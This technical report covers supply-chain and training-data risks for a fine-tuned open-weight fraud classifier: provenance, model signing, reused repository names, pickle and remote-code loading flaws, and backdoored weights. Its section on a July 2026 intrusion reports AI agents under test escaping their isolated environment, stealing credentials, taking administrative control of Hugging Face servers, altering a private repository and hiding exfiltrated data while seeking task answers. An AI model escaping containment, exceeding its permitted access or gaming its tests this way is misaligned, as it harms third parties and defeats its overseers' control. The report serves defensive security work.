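# Securing a fine-tuned open-weight fraud classifier: supply-chain and training-data risks

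## What a fine-tuned fraud classifier is and who would attack it

A fraud classifier is a model that scores each payment, insurance claim or message by how likely it is to be fraudulent. Banks and payment firms have mostly trained these models from scratch on their own records, often using gradient-boosted decision trees (such as XGBoost), which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. In a newer approach, the bank downloads a model that someone else has trained, trains it further on its own past cases and runs it on live traffic. A model is open-weight if anyone may download its weights, the numbers it learned in training, even if its maker has not published the training data and code.

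Fine-tuning an open-weight model can save a bank a good deal of labelling and computing, but it also lets outsiders influence a system that decides which payments go through. People outside the bank made the downloaded model, and nobody can tell how it will respond to a given input by reading its several billion weights. The bank's own data is also a risk, because fraudsters make payments that end up in the records used to train the model.

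### From download to retraining

This report uses an invented bank, "the example bank", which handles 10 million payments a month, 10,000 of them fraudulent. The bank downloads a base model from a model registry, a site such as Hugging Face where anyone can get model files. Most of the download consists of weights, the numbers set during training that determine the model's output for a given input. The download also includes a configuration file, usually the files used to split text into units the model can process, and sometimes program code.

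The bank then fine-tunes the model by training it further on past payments, each labelled fraudulent or legitimate. The training program repeatedly runs a case through the model, compares the output with the label and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The bank can train all the weights, but more often it freezes them and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, which it stores in a separate file. The usual method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), keeps a weight matrix W frozen and has the model compute with W + (α/r)BA. B and A are two thin matrices that share a short side of length r, the rank, and α is a fixed scaling number. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 8, training has to set 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in full fine-tuning. *How Small Can You Go?* (Huang, Drietomský and colleagues, 2026), a study from the card network Mastercard,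 used rank 8 as its standard setting. At rank 32, its adapter for a model of 3.35 billion parameters had 60.5 million weights, 1.8% of the whole. This matters for security because the other 98% or so goes into production exactly as it came from the registry.

The fine-tuned model gives each payment a fraud score, here a probability, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. The example bank blocks every payment with a predicted fraud probability of 10% or more. Blocking a payment has a lower expected cost than allowing it when p × L exceeds (1 − p) × C, where p is the probability of fraud, L is the loss from a missed fraud and C is the cost of blocking an honest customer. A 10% threshold is therefore right for a bank that counts a missed fraud as nine times as costly as a wrongly blocked payment.

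Before release, the bank validates the model on payments that it held back from training, preferably later ones, since fraud changes. For a typical month the result is this:

| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 6,000 | 19,000 | 25,000 |
| Passed | 4,000 | 9,971,000 | 9,975,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,000,000 |

Recall, the share of frauds that the model flags, is 6,000 out of 10,000, or 60%. Precision, the share of flagged payments that are frauds, is 6,000 out of 25,000, or 24%. Accuracy is useless here because the model is right on 99.77% of payments, while a model that never blocked anything would be right on 99.9%.

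A release check requires more than good results on held-out data. *Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML* (Naik, Dintakurthi and Wang, 2026) describes a release gate for language models used in fraud and anti-money-laundering work. Investigators first decide the correct answers for a set of cases. Fixed rules then reject malformed outputs, and reference metrics and a panel of other language models grade the rest. The team promotes the candidate model or rolls it back, then monitors the candidate on live traffic. Each stage logs the versions of the data, model and adapter.

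*Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes live scoring at the payments company Ant International. Each card payment triggers one request. A feature platform gathers the details of the payment and the recent history of the user, card and device. A model server then computes the score, and a strategy platform combines it with business rules and returns the decision, all within 250 milliseconds. Ant intervenes on a fixed share of payments, the riskiest 0.5%, whereas the example bank uses a fixed probability threshold, which flags 0.25% of payments.

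Fraudsters then change their methods, and new labels arrive, mostly from customers who dispute a payment. The bank fine-tunes the model again on a data set that now includes data from the period when the previous version was in use.

### Who holds the weights

Three kinds of pretrained model turn up in fraud work, and they differ in a way that decides who could have tampered with them.

Language models have the most freely available weights. A bank can download Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma or OpenAI's GPT-OSS and fine-tune it to read payment descriptions, dispute notes or customer messages. Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN and TabICL, are pretrained on many tables, most of them synthetic, and label a new row using labelled example rows supplied with it. Their weights can also be downloaded, but the licences vary widely.

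Companies keep their payment foundation models in-house. Visa Research trained the model in *TransactionGPT* (2025) on billions of Visa transactions and keeps the data and weights internal. *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) presents another Visa model of this kind. Ant trained its Antom model, which has about 7 billion parameters, mainly on its own payment data. *CADENCE* (Wu and Huang, 2026) lists similar efforts at Revolut, Nubank and Featurespace. JPMorganChase has built a single model for fraud detection, authorization prediction and payment retries, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Builds One AI Model to Catch 85% More Fraud* (2026).

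These firms have reasons to train their own models. Yeh and colleagues argue that general tabular models learn how the columns of a table relate but miss the order of the rows, which in payments shows how a customer behaves over time. They also argue that language models require a lot of compute and handle continuous numbers, such as payment amounts, poorly. The Visa Research team compared its own model with a language model on a related task, predicting the category of the merchant a customer will pay next. Its model, with 56 million parameters, outperformed a fine-tuned Llama 2 with 7 billion and took 0.27 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 84.9 for Llama 2.

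The reported gains in detection are large, but some are better supported than others. Ant's are the best documented. From June to October 2026, the company randomly assigned payments to the new model or to one of two older ones, under the same rules and the same budget. Losses as a share of payment value were 37.88% lower with the new model than with the regularly refitted XGBoost model. In an opening phase when no model could intervene, the 0.5% of transactions that the new model scored highest included 29.79% of the risky ones, compared with 7.39% for XGBoost. Visa reports a 22% improvement over a production model for TransactionGPT and 111% for TREASURE, but these are relative changes in in-house measures of abnormal behaviour, so an outsider can't translate them into frauds caught. PYMNTS reports that JPMorganChase's improvement was up to 85.5% for card fraud and 27.4% for ACH, the American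 system for transfers between bank accounts.

A firm that trains its own payment model and keeps the weights private mostly avoids relying on an outside publisher, but it can still depend on someone else's weights for part of the model's input. The best TransactionGPT variant started from merchant-category representations produced by a language model, which raised its gain in anomaly detection from 19.2% to 22.5%. *CADENCE*, a cash-flow model for business lending, uses a fine-tuned language model to label transactions and a frozen text encoder to represent the names of payers and payees.

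### Open weights in fraud and payment work

The clearest documented case of an open-weight model in production at a large payment firm is Mastercard's. Huang and colleagues describe an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a LoRA adapter that turns raw transaction descriptions, which mix merchant names, reference numbers and address fragments, into ten clean fields. They list fraud detection as one use for these fields, but the model itself does not decide what is fraud, nor does it authorize or settle payments.

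Without fine-tuning, Llama reached an F1 of at most 69.8% on 1,213 test records (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low). A rank-8 adapter trained on 6,125 labelled descriptions raised this to 96.75%, and the production version scores 96.95%. The team tests new base models on a separate workstation outside the production environment, because models are released faster than the rules allow the team to bring them into production. Only the best adapters move on to production. This separation is sensible, but it means the workstation that holds the training data also opens the newest and least examined downloads.

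Naik and colleagues describe a system closer to actual fraud work. It runs Llama and Qwen on the institution's own machines, with several adapters sharing one base model. One adapter might classify the underlying offence while another extracts risk factors. They argue for self-hosting because outside services raise data governance questions, share capacity with other customers, may refuse to answer because of their content policies, and have unpredictable costs. However, their measurements are of speed and use public synthetic data. After tuning, the system handled 3,600 requests an hour. The example bank sees about 14,000 payments an hour, so a system like this is better suited to reviewing suspicious cases than to scoring every payment.

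Small models also do well on text alone. *Efficient Financial Fraud Detection on Mobile Devices Using Lightweight Large Language Models* (Senevirathna and Sumanathilaka, 2025) reports accuracy of about 99.5% for compact Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned to spot fraud in text on a phone. The models were tested in an experiment, not deployed, and as the example bank shows, accuracy means little unless we know the share of frauds in the test data.

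On transaction tables, general language models still trail specialised classifiers. Tan, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs*, tested six open-weight models on four public fraud data sets. Given only the transaction and a request to rate it, no model exceeded an F1 of 0.14 on any of them. The researchers then tried two remedies. In one, the prompt also contained 20 similar past transactions with their labels. In the other, they fine-tuned three of the models with LoRA. On IEEE-CIS, a real-world data set and the only one of the four with a rich set of features, the results were:

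| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, prompt only | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-14B with similar cases | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 3-12B, fine-tuned | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, fine-tuned | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| XGBoost | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| TabM (a neural network for tables) | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The fine-tuned language models are about as precise as XGBoost but miss more than half of the frauds. On CCFRAUD, however, a simulated data set with few features, all three beat XGBoost, with F1 between 0.55 and 0.61 against 0.48, and only TabM still beat them, at 0.66. The models were fine-tuned with an adapter in a single pass over the data, so a bank that fine-tuned more extensively might do better. Still, an open-weight language model today is most likely to be used alongside the transaction scorer,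 where it reads text and supplies fields or summaries. An attacker who corrupts it there affects the blocking decision indirectly, through a wrong merchant name or a missing risk factor that the scorer does not check for.

### TabPFN and TabICL

Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL look like the more natural fit, since payments are rows in a table, but as of December 2026 no named bank or payment firm appears to have published an account of using either to score fraud in production. The closest is a remark by Taktile, which sells decision software and offers TabPFN on its platform, that the model is already proving valuable for fraud checks. Taktile names no bank and gives no figures. The banking case studies from Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, cover car-loan approvals at Creditplus and financial forecasting at TD Bank. *TabPFN-3* (Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues,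 2026) reports that Creditplus will use distilled versions, which are smaller models trained to imitate the large one.

Licensing may be part of the explanation. The TabPFN code is under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence, but the model documentation from Prior Labs puts the weights of versions 2.5, 2.6, 3 and 3.5 under non-commercial terms that extend to fine-tuned versions and to the model's outputs. A bank may test these weights on its own data for free, but to use them in production it needs a paid licence or the company's hosted service. Grinsztajn and colleagues state that the ban covers using outputs in internal commercial decisions, which surely include blocking a payment. Only the older version 2 weights are free for commercial use, under Apache 2.0 with an added attribution requirement. According to PyPI's *TabPFN* page, the software downloads version 3.5 by default, so a team that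 keeps the standard settings gets restricted weights.

TabICL's licensing is simpler. AutoGluon, an open-source machine-learning toolkit that includes TabICL, lists its licence as BSD-3-Clause, which permits commercial use. In *TabICLv2*, Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) released the code for both pretraining and running the model.

TabPFN-3.5 is also limited to a million rows of context, about a tenth of one month's data at the example bank. A random sample of that size would contain only about 1,000 frauds. The bank would have to choose which rows to include, and anyone with influence over that choice could affect the scores.

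### The attackers and what they are after

Four sorts of people could attack the example bank's classifier, and they start from very different positions.

| Attacker | What they can touch | What they usually want |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudster | Their own payments, accounts and messages, and through these a sliver of the next training set | Their own frauds to pass |
| Malicious publisher | The base model or adapter and every file shipped with it, before the download | Access to the bank's machines, or hidden behaviour to use or sell |
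| Intruder at a supplier | Whatever the supplier delivers or holds: model files, labelled data, a hosted server | The same as the publisher, plus copies of the bank's data |
| Insider | Labels, training runs, thresholds, stored models, logs | A share of the fraud, data to sell, or revenge |

The fraudster is the weakest of the four attackers and by far the most numerous. Fraudsters can't see the classifier's score, only whether a payment went through, but they can try again with another card. A publisher who uploads a tampered model controls billions of weights but doesn't know which bank will download it, which fields that bank will feed in or where it will set its threshold. Hidden behaviour in a fraud model also earns nothing until somebody makes a payment that triggers it, so the publisher must either commit fraud or find a partner who will. An attack that runs code when the bank opens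 the file doesn't require such a partner.

An intruder at a supplier can do what a malicious publisher can, but under a name the bank already trusts, and may know who the supplier's customers are. The insider knows the features, the threshold and the retraining schedule, and can alter labels one at a time during ordinary work. Firms that train their own payment model from scratch largely avoid the risk from a malicious publisher, but they face the other three attackers much as the example bank does.

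Attackers have three main goals, and the example bank's figures show how different these would look to the bank. Suppose an attacker makes the model miss 50 chosen frauds a month that it would otherwise have caught. Recall falls from 60% to 59.5% and precision from 24% to 23.8%. If each fraud has a 60% chance of being caught, independently of the rest, chance alone moves the number caught each month by about 49 in either direction, so nobody watching the totals would notice the attack.

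An attacker who makes the model worse for everyone causes a much larger change in its results. If recall drops to 40%, another 2,000 frauds get through each month. The attacker can also make the model block more honest payments. If the number blocked doubles to 38,000, precision falls to 13.6%, customers complain, and the bank may respond by raising the threshold, which lets more fraud through. Degrading the model this way suits an extortionist or a saboteur, but it serves a fraudster poorly because rival gangs share the benefit and the bank soon retrains the model.

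An attacker could also steal the training data or the weights, which wouldn't change the classifier's scores. The training data contains customers' payment histories, which can be sold. With a working copy of the model, a thief can test frauds in private until one scores below 10%, and then send only that one. If the base model is public, the thief only needs to steal the adapter. At two bytes per weight, Mastercard's 60.5-million-weight example would fit in a file of about 120 megabytes.

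## Provenance: knowing where the weights came from

Provenance is the evidence of who made a model, from what and by which steps, and that its files have not changed since. The example bank needs this evidence because a malicious publisher, or an intruder at a supplier, does the damage before the download arrives. A bank that says it knows where its weights came from could be making any of four claims:

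- Identity: a particular person or organisation published the model.
- Integrity: the files are identical to the ones the publisher released.
- Lineage: the model derives from a particular base model and particular data.
- Process: a particular program, run in a particular place, produced the files.

Each claim can be true while the others are false. For example, a file may be unchanged since a criminal uploaded it, and a well-known company may publish weights without describing the data they were trained on.

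### What each kind of record supports

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, its checksum. With SHA-256, the usual choice, the checksum has 64 hexadecimal digits. Changing a single weight produces a different checksum, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same one, so two files with matching checksums can be treated as identical. But the bank must get the checksum it compares against from a place the attacker can't alter. If a registry displays the checksum beside the file, an intruder who replaces the file can replace the checksum too.

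Models on Hugging Face are Git repositories, which keep past versions under identifiers computed from their contents. If the bank pins one of these versions in its code, it won't receive the publisher's later changes. Pinning does not establish who the publisher is, and unless the bank recomputes the checksums itself, it still relies on Hugging Face to deliver the right files.

A digital signature ties a set of checksums to whoever held a secret key. A signed build record, generated by the system that produced the files, lists the inputs and program that system used. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a common framework for such records. According to the description of the open-source model-signing project on Ecosyste.ms, signatures guard against tampering after publication, while SLSA guards against tampering during the build.

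A bill of materials lists a model's components, such as its base model, data sets and software. CycloneDX, a format for these lists, has a version for machine learning and is standardised as ECMA-424, according to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026). Anyone can edit an unsigned list. A signature shows who made the list, but its contents can still be false.

| | Identity | Integrity | Lineage | Process |
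|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum | No | Yes, against a trusted reference | No | No |
| Pinned revision | No | Partly | No | No |
| Digital signature | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Signed build record | Of the builder | Yes, for the listed outputs | For the listed inputs | Yes |
| Bill of materials | Only if signed | Only if signed and with checksums | As its author states it | Partly |

Publishers document a model's lineage less than any other claim about it. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted the metadata tags on 1,922,385 Hugging Face models and found that 29.6% of the models had a tag naming a base model and 7.1% had one naming a training data set. These tags are only the uploaders' own statements.

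### Signing and verifying a model

The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, published a common format for model signatures in 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that one signature covers a whole bundle of files, including weights, configuration and tokenizer. The publisher can sign with an ordinary key, with a company certificate or through Sigstore, a free service that spares publishers from guarding a long-lived secret key. *Sentry* (2025) describes Sigstore as a combination of an identity login, certificates and a public log. With Sigstore, signing works like this:

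1. The publisher's software computes a checksum for every file in the model's folder and writes them all into a list, the manifest.
2. The publisher logs in with an existing account, for example at Google or GitHub. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that links this identity to a newly made public key.
3. The software signs the manifest with the matching private key, which it then discards.
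4. Sigstore records the event in a log to which anyone can add but from which nobody can quietly delete.
5. The software saves the signature, the certificate and the proof of the log entry in a separate file, so the model itself stays as it was.

To verify the model, the bank tells its software which identity to expect and which login provider should have confirmed it. The software checks that the certificate is genuine and names that identity, that the signature matches the manifest, and that the log contains the entry. It then recomputes the checksum of every file and compares it with the manifest. If an attacker has changed one weight, this comparison fails. If the attacker has also rewritten the manifest to match, the signature check fails.

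The check is only as good as the expected identity the bank enters. Anyone with an email account can produce a valid Sigstore signature, so a bank that accepts any valid signature learns very little from the check. The bank has to ask the publisher which identity signs the publisher's releases, using a channel other than the model's download page.

Sigstore's log protects against a registry that gives one customer a tampered file and everyone else the real one. Google (2025) recommends Sigstore as the default for this reason. PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* advises publishers to watch the log for signatures under their name that they did not make. Someone who takes over a publisher's login can sign as that publisher, and the bank's software would accept the signed file.

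### How many publishers sign

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 and describes itself as the first major model hub to offer this. HiddenLayer, a security company, reports that Google's Kaggle is adopting the format too. Nobody appears to have published a count of signed models on Hugging Face, where the example bank gets its models.

Ordinary software offers a loose comparison, since a commit, a change that a programmer saves to a code repository, is much smaller than a model release. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) examined 5.87 billion commits and found signatures on 17.59% of them. Only 0.02% of the signed commits, roughly 200,000, used the family of certificates that includes Sigstore, so keyless signing is still rare even among programmers.

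*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that publishers who sign their models commonly sign only some files, such as the weights, and treat templates and configuration files as code that anyone may adjust later. A template wraps the input text in the format the model expects, so an attacker who edits it can change the model's answers without changing the weights. Signing and checking the whole bundle of files blocks the attack described in the paper, but open model hubs rarely do this.

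A bank can sign its copy of the weights with a company certificate on the day it arrives and have every later stage check that signature. The signature proves nothing about what happened before arrival, but it protects the files from then on. The bank can also sign its adapter and build records. The release gate that Naik and colleagues describe already logs the versions of the data, model and adapter, and recording a checksum for each would make that log much harder to dispute.

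### Reused and look-alike names

Most code that fetches a model from Hugging Face identifies it by an account name and a model name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), a study from the security group Unit 42, showed that this is weak because a stranger can register an organisation's account name after the organisation deletes its account. The stranger can then create a model under the same model name and wait for other people's software to download it.

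If the owner deletes the account without transferring its models, users see an error and may notice that something has changed. A transfer is harder to spot. When one company buys another and moves its models to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, and everyone's software keeps working. If the old account is then deleted, a stranger who registers its name can break the redirect and serve users a different model without any change or error in their code.

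Saraf and Balassiano looked for models that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still offered although the original accounts no longer existed. They registered some of the account names and uploaded models containing code that connected back to their own servers. Both platforms deployed the models, and the researchers gained access to the machines running them. Vertex AI had marked its listing with a green tick, which meant only that the model could be deployed there. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for orphaned models. The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names that could be registered again.

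Pinning a revision prevents this attack. Any new files the stranger uploads get new identifiers, so a request for the old identifier either fails or, if the stranger has copied the project's full history, returns the original files. Keeping an internal copy also works. So does checking a signature, because registering an account name doesn't give the stranger the publisher's login.

Other attackers publish malicious repositories under their own accounts. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму*, reports that Pluto Security found 31 such repositories under seven accounts, many posing as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. The most popular, from an account called MENXIANGYU, had 28,412 downloads by 28 October 2026 and contained no model, only a script that installed hidden cryptocurrency-mining software. Hugging Face's automatic scanners missed it. After Hugging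 Face removed the first accounts, 19 more repositories appeared within days. Pluto Security warns that the number of downloads is not the number of infections, and estimates that the attacker's main wallet took in only about $5,000.

A more careful imitation appeared in May 2026. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that copied the description page of OpenAI's Privacy Filter almost word for word and recorded over 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. It was among the site's top trending repositories, so a bank that took popularity as a sign of safety would have been reassured. A checksum wouldn't have exposed the publisher's false identity in either case, because each victim received exactly the file that the attacker had uploaded.

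### Models converted by a stranger

Many models on Hugging Face are copies that someone other than the maker has converted. The most common conversion is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. An 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 at 4 bits, so a bank can run the smaller copy on cheaper hardware. Even if the person who converted it is honest, every checksum has changed and the maker's signature no longer applies. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* calls this a verifiability gap. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that each transformation requires a new measurement and signature.

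The converter can sign the new copy, but the bank then has to trust the converter as well as the maker. Sometimes this is reasonable. After its July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face analysed the attack with NVIDIA's quantised copy of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. If the converter is unknown, the bank would do better to download the original, verify it and convert it itself. It could also check the converter's copy by repeating the conversion with the same program and settings and comparing checksums, provided that the program gives the same output every time.

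### Testing lineage from answers or weights

If the paperwork is missing, the bank can try to infer lineage from the model. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, built a test that needs only a model's answers. It gives the suspect model g and the supposed parent f the same T random pieces of text and counts how often they pick the same next token, the word or word fragment that follows:

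μ = (number of texts on which f and g agree) / T

Unrelated models also agree often, so the test also measures how often g agrees with a set of control models that are not its parent. It identifies f as the parent only if g agrees with f significantly more often than with every control. Suppose that g agrees with Llama on 600 of 1,000 texts and with the closest control on 450. If we treat the two counts as independent, the gap is nearly seven standard errors, far too large to be chance.

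The test reached 90–95% precision and 80–90% recall on over 600 Hugging Face models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. It therefore missed 10–20% of the models that were derived from the supposed parent, and 5–10% of its positive findings were wrong. Precision would be lower for a bank that screened many models if few of them were derived from the parent in question. Nikolić and colleagues also assume that nobody is trying to evade the test, and they acknowledge that heavy retraining or deliberately added noise can hide the relationship.

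A bank that has both sets of weights can compare them directly. With a LoRA adapter, the base model stays frozen, so its files' checksums should match the original's. After full fine-tuning, the weights have usually moved only a little from the parent's, whereas the weights of two models trained from different random starting points have almost no position-by-position resemblance. Someone can also fool this comparison by reordering the units inside a layer, together with their connections, so that the weights no longer line up but every answer stays the same. The error rates above come from tests of answers and don't apply to comparisons of weights.

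Lineage tests also can't rule out tampering. A copy of Llama that a criminal has tampered with is still derived from Llama, and a good test should identify it as such. Signatures have a similar limit. If the maker is malicious, the signature still verifies and correctly identifies the maker, but the files may contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the maker trained into them. The bank then knows who is responsible, which may deter a company with a reputation to protect but not someone with a new account.

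### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the internal systems of the Hugging Face registry. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the tests in an isolated environment with some safeguards switched off. The agents escaped to the internet through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to their tasks.

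On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public data set, confirmed that they let anyone holding them upload files as those users, and shared them with the other agents. The next day an agent published a malicious data set. When Hugging Face's servers processed it, they returned some of their own local files, including production passwords and keys. A second flaw in the same data-processing system let the agents run commands, and they eventually ran code on 41 of the servers that process data sets. In under 13 hours they went from a single server process to administrative access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together).

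The agents then collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) adds that they took a key for signing identity tokens, which let them create valid tokens themselves. They downloaded four private code repositories. On 13 July they changed a private source repository, opened a draft request to merge the change and triggered the automatic build system. The request was closed and the branch deleted, and the change did not reach any release.

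Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible for the incident. The disclosure reported unauthorised access to a limited number of internal data sets and several credentials. The company had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, data sets or Spaces (hosted apps), and it described its container images and published packages as "verified clean". On 20 July, OpenAI connected the incident to its own tests, and it said so publicly the next day.

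Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July. Its summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of them failed. According to the summary, the only customer content the agents accessed was five data sets, apparently connected with the test solutions, and the intrusion affected no other customer-facing models, data sets, Spaces or packages. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research also reviewed the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July.

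### "No evidence of tampering" and proof of integrity

Hugging Face used different words for its models and its packages, and the difference matters to a bank. According to noze, the published packages and container images matched their expected checksums. This proves that each file compared was intact, as long as the intruders could not alter the expected values. For the models, "no evidence of tampering" means that investigators looked for signs of a change and found none. How much assurance this gives depends on how likely they were to find a change if there had been one.

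Suppose, for illustration, that before the search the bank puts the chance that someone altered its model at 5%. If the search had an 80% chance of detecting an alteration, finding nothing lowers that figure to about 1%. If the search had only a 25% chance, finding nothing lowers it to about 3.8%.

Hugging Face's search was thorough, but it depended on the logs it could recover and decode. noze reports that a simple scan of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and that investigators found the rest after working out how the agents had disguised their data. noze also reports that the review found no unauthorised commits or branches, while OpenAI's later report describes the changed repository and the deleted branch. Both accounts can be true if the review looked at what remained, since an attacker may remove evidence of changes.

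The agents probably did not alter the public models. They were looking for test answers, and changing the base model of a bank's fraud classifier would not have helped them. Another intruder with the same access might have wanted to alter the models.

A checksum recorded before the breach would let the example bank check whether its own model had been altered, without relying on anyone's logs. Suppose the bank downloaded a base model on 1 June, pinned the revision and stored the checksum of every file on a system that Hugging Face could not reach. On 17 July it downloads the same revision again and recomputes the checksums. If they all match, nobody has altered those files since 1 June. If one differs, the bank stops using the new copy and investigates. The comparison can't show that the model was safe on 1 June, and it doesn't help with a model that the bank first downloaded on 12 July.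 For that model, the bank would need a publisher's signature with a log entry from before the breach.

The bank should repeat the check whenever it loads the model, because its internal store can be a target too. During the same period, OpenAI's agents tricked the company's own Artifactory into storing an image (a packaged program) they controlled under a trusted image's name. A bank that keeps its models in such a store faces the same problem. OpenAI found no evidence that any system ran the substitute, but a system that requested the image by name would have accepted it unless it checked for the original's checksum.

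## Model files that run code when loaded

A download with the right publisher's name and matching checksums can still harm the example bank in two ways. When a program opens a malicious file, the attacker's instructions run on the computer with all the rights of the employee or service that opened the file. Malicious weights are only numbers and do nothing until the model scores a payment, when they may produce the decision the attacker wants.

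The bank can stop a file from running code by refusing the file types and settings that allow it, without knowing how the model behaves. No file format keeps out malicious weights, because a backdoored model's file has the same structure as a clean model's. Code in a file can steal a password within seconds, even if the bank later rejects the model, while malicious weights harm the bank only if it uses the model.

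### Pickle and safetensors

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and PyTorch, the most widely used machine-learning framework, has long relied on it for models. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a pickle file is a small program, which Python loads by following its instructions one at a time. Most instructions rebuild simple values such as numbers and lists, but some import a Python function by name and call it, which is necessary for rebuilding complicated objects. The file's author chooses the function, and the format doesn't limit the choice to functions related to models. An attacker can choose one that runs operating-system commands, and it will run before the user has a model to inspect.

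Pickle is still common. Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained a pickle model in March 2025. Adapters can use the format too. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, May 2026) described a repository of supposed LoRA weights whose pickle files ran commands, read sensitive files and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged the repository as unsafe, but anyone could still download it.

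Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022, is much more limited. The file begins with a list of tensors (the arrays that hold the weights), giving each one's name, number type, shape and position. The numbers themselves come after the list. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, points out that the loader also rejects a file whose listed tensors don't fill it exactly, so an attacker can't append a program to the end. GGUF, a popular format for running language models on ordinary computers, lacks this protection because its loaders ignore whatever follows the last tensor.

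Safetensors does not restrict the values of the weights, so a safetensors file can still contain a backdoored model. The format also does not control what is in the other files in the repository.

### Code outside the weight file

Some models have a design that the standard software doesn't include, so the publisher supplies Python files that define it. Hugging Face's transformers library, which loads most open-weight language models, is meant to run these files only if the user turns on the trust_remote_code setting. Once running, the code has the same access to the machine as any other program the user starts.

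*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. None of the five model platforms it studied fully isolates this code from the user's machine. Custom code is much more common among the models a bank is likely to want. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) checked the 60 top text-generation models on Hugging Face and found that nearly half needed the setting that allows custom code to run.

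Flaws in the loading software have let code run even with the setting off. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes the one that probably matters most to a bank. A model's configuration file could name a second repository as the source of a component that speeds up the model, and Transformers would download that component and run its code without warning. The flaw appeared in version 4.56.0, released in August 2025, and was fixed in version 5.3.0 in March 2026. It affected only machines that also had the optional kernels package.

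Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of the affected versions in that period, and about 1.7 million of the optional package. The 1.7 million figure is the better guide to exposure, though neither figure is a count of victims. Nearly three months after the fix, affected versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes another case in transformers 5.2.0, in which loading one type of image-matching model could override the user's refusal to run remote code.

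*FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes a related problem in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for generating images, video and audio. The library checked a repository for custom code, then loaded the files about 0.3 seconds later. An attacker who changed the repository in between could get unapproved code past the check. Another variant worked on copies already saved to disk, because loading from a local folder skipped the check. An internal copy of a model therefore doesn't protect a bank if the copy includes the publisher's code. Version 0.38.0 of diffusers fixed these flaws.

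A bank has little reason to install diffusers on a machine that trains a fraud classifier. But Zaban and Shani also reported a similar timing flaw in transformers that could let a publisher swap the code after the user had approved it. The software prints a warning but still runs the new code. Pinning the revisions of both the code and the weights prevents the swap.

Even converting a model to a safer format can run code. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers SEW convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a flaw in a conversion program for one family of speech models. The program inserted text from the downloaded file into Python code and then ran that code.

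### Malware found on Hugging Face

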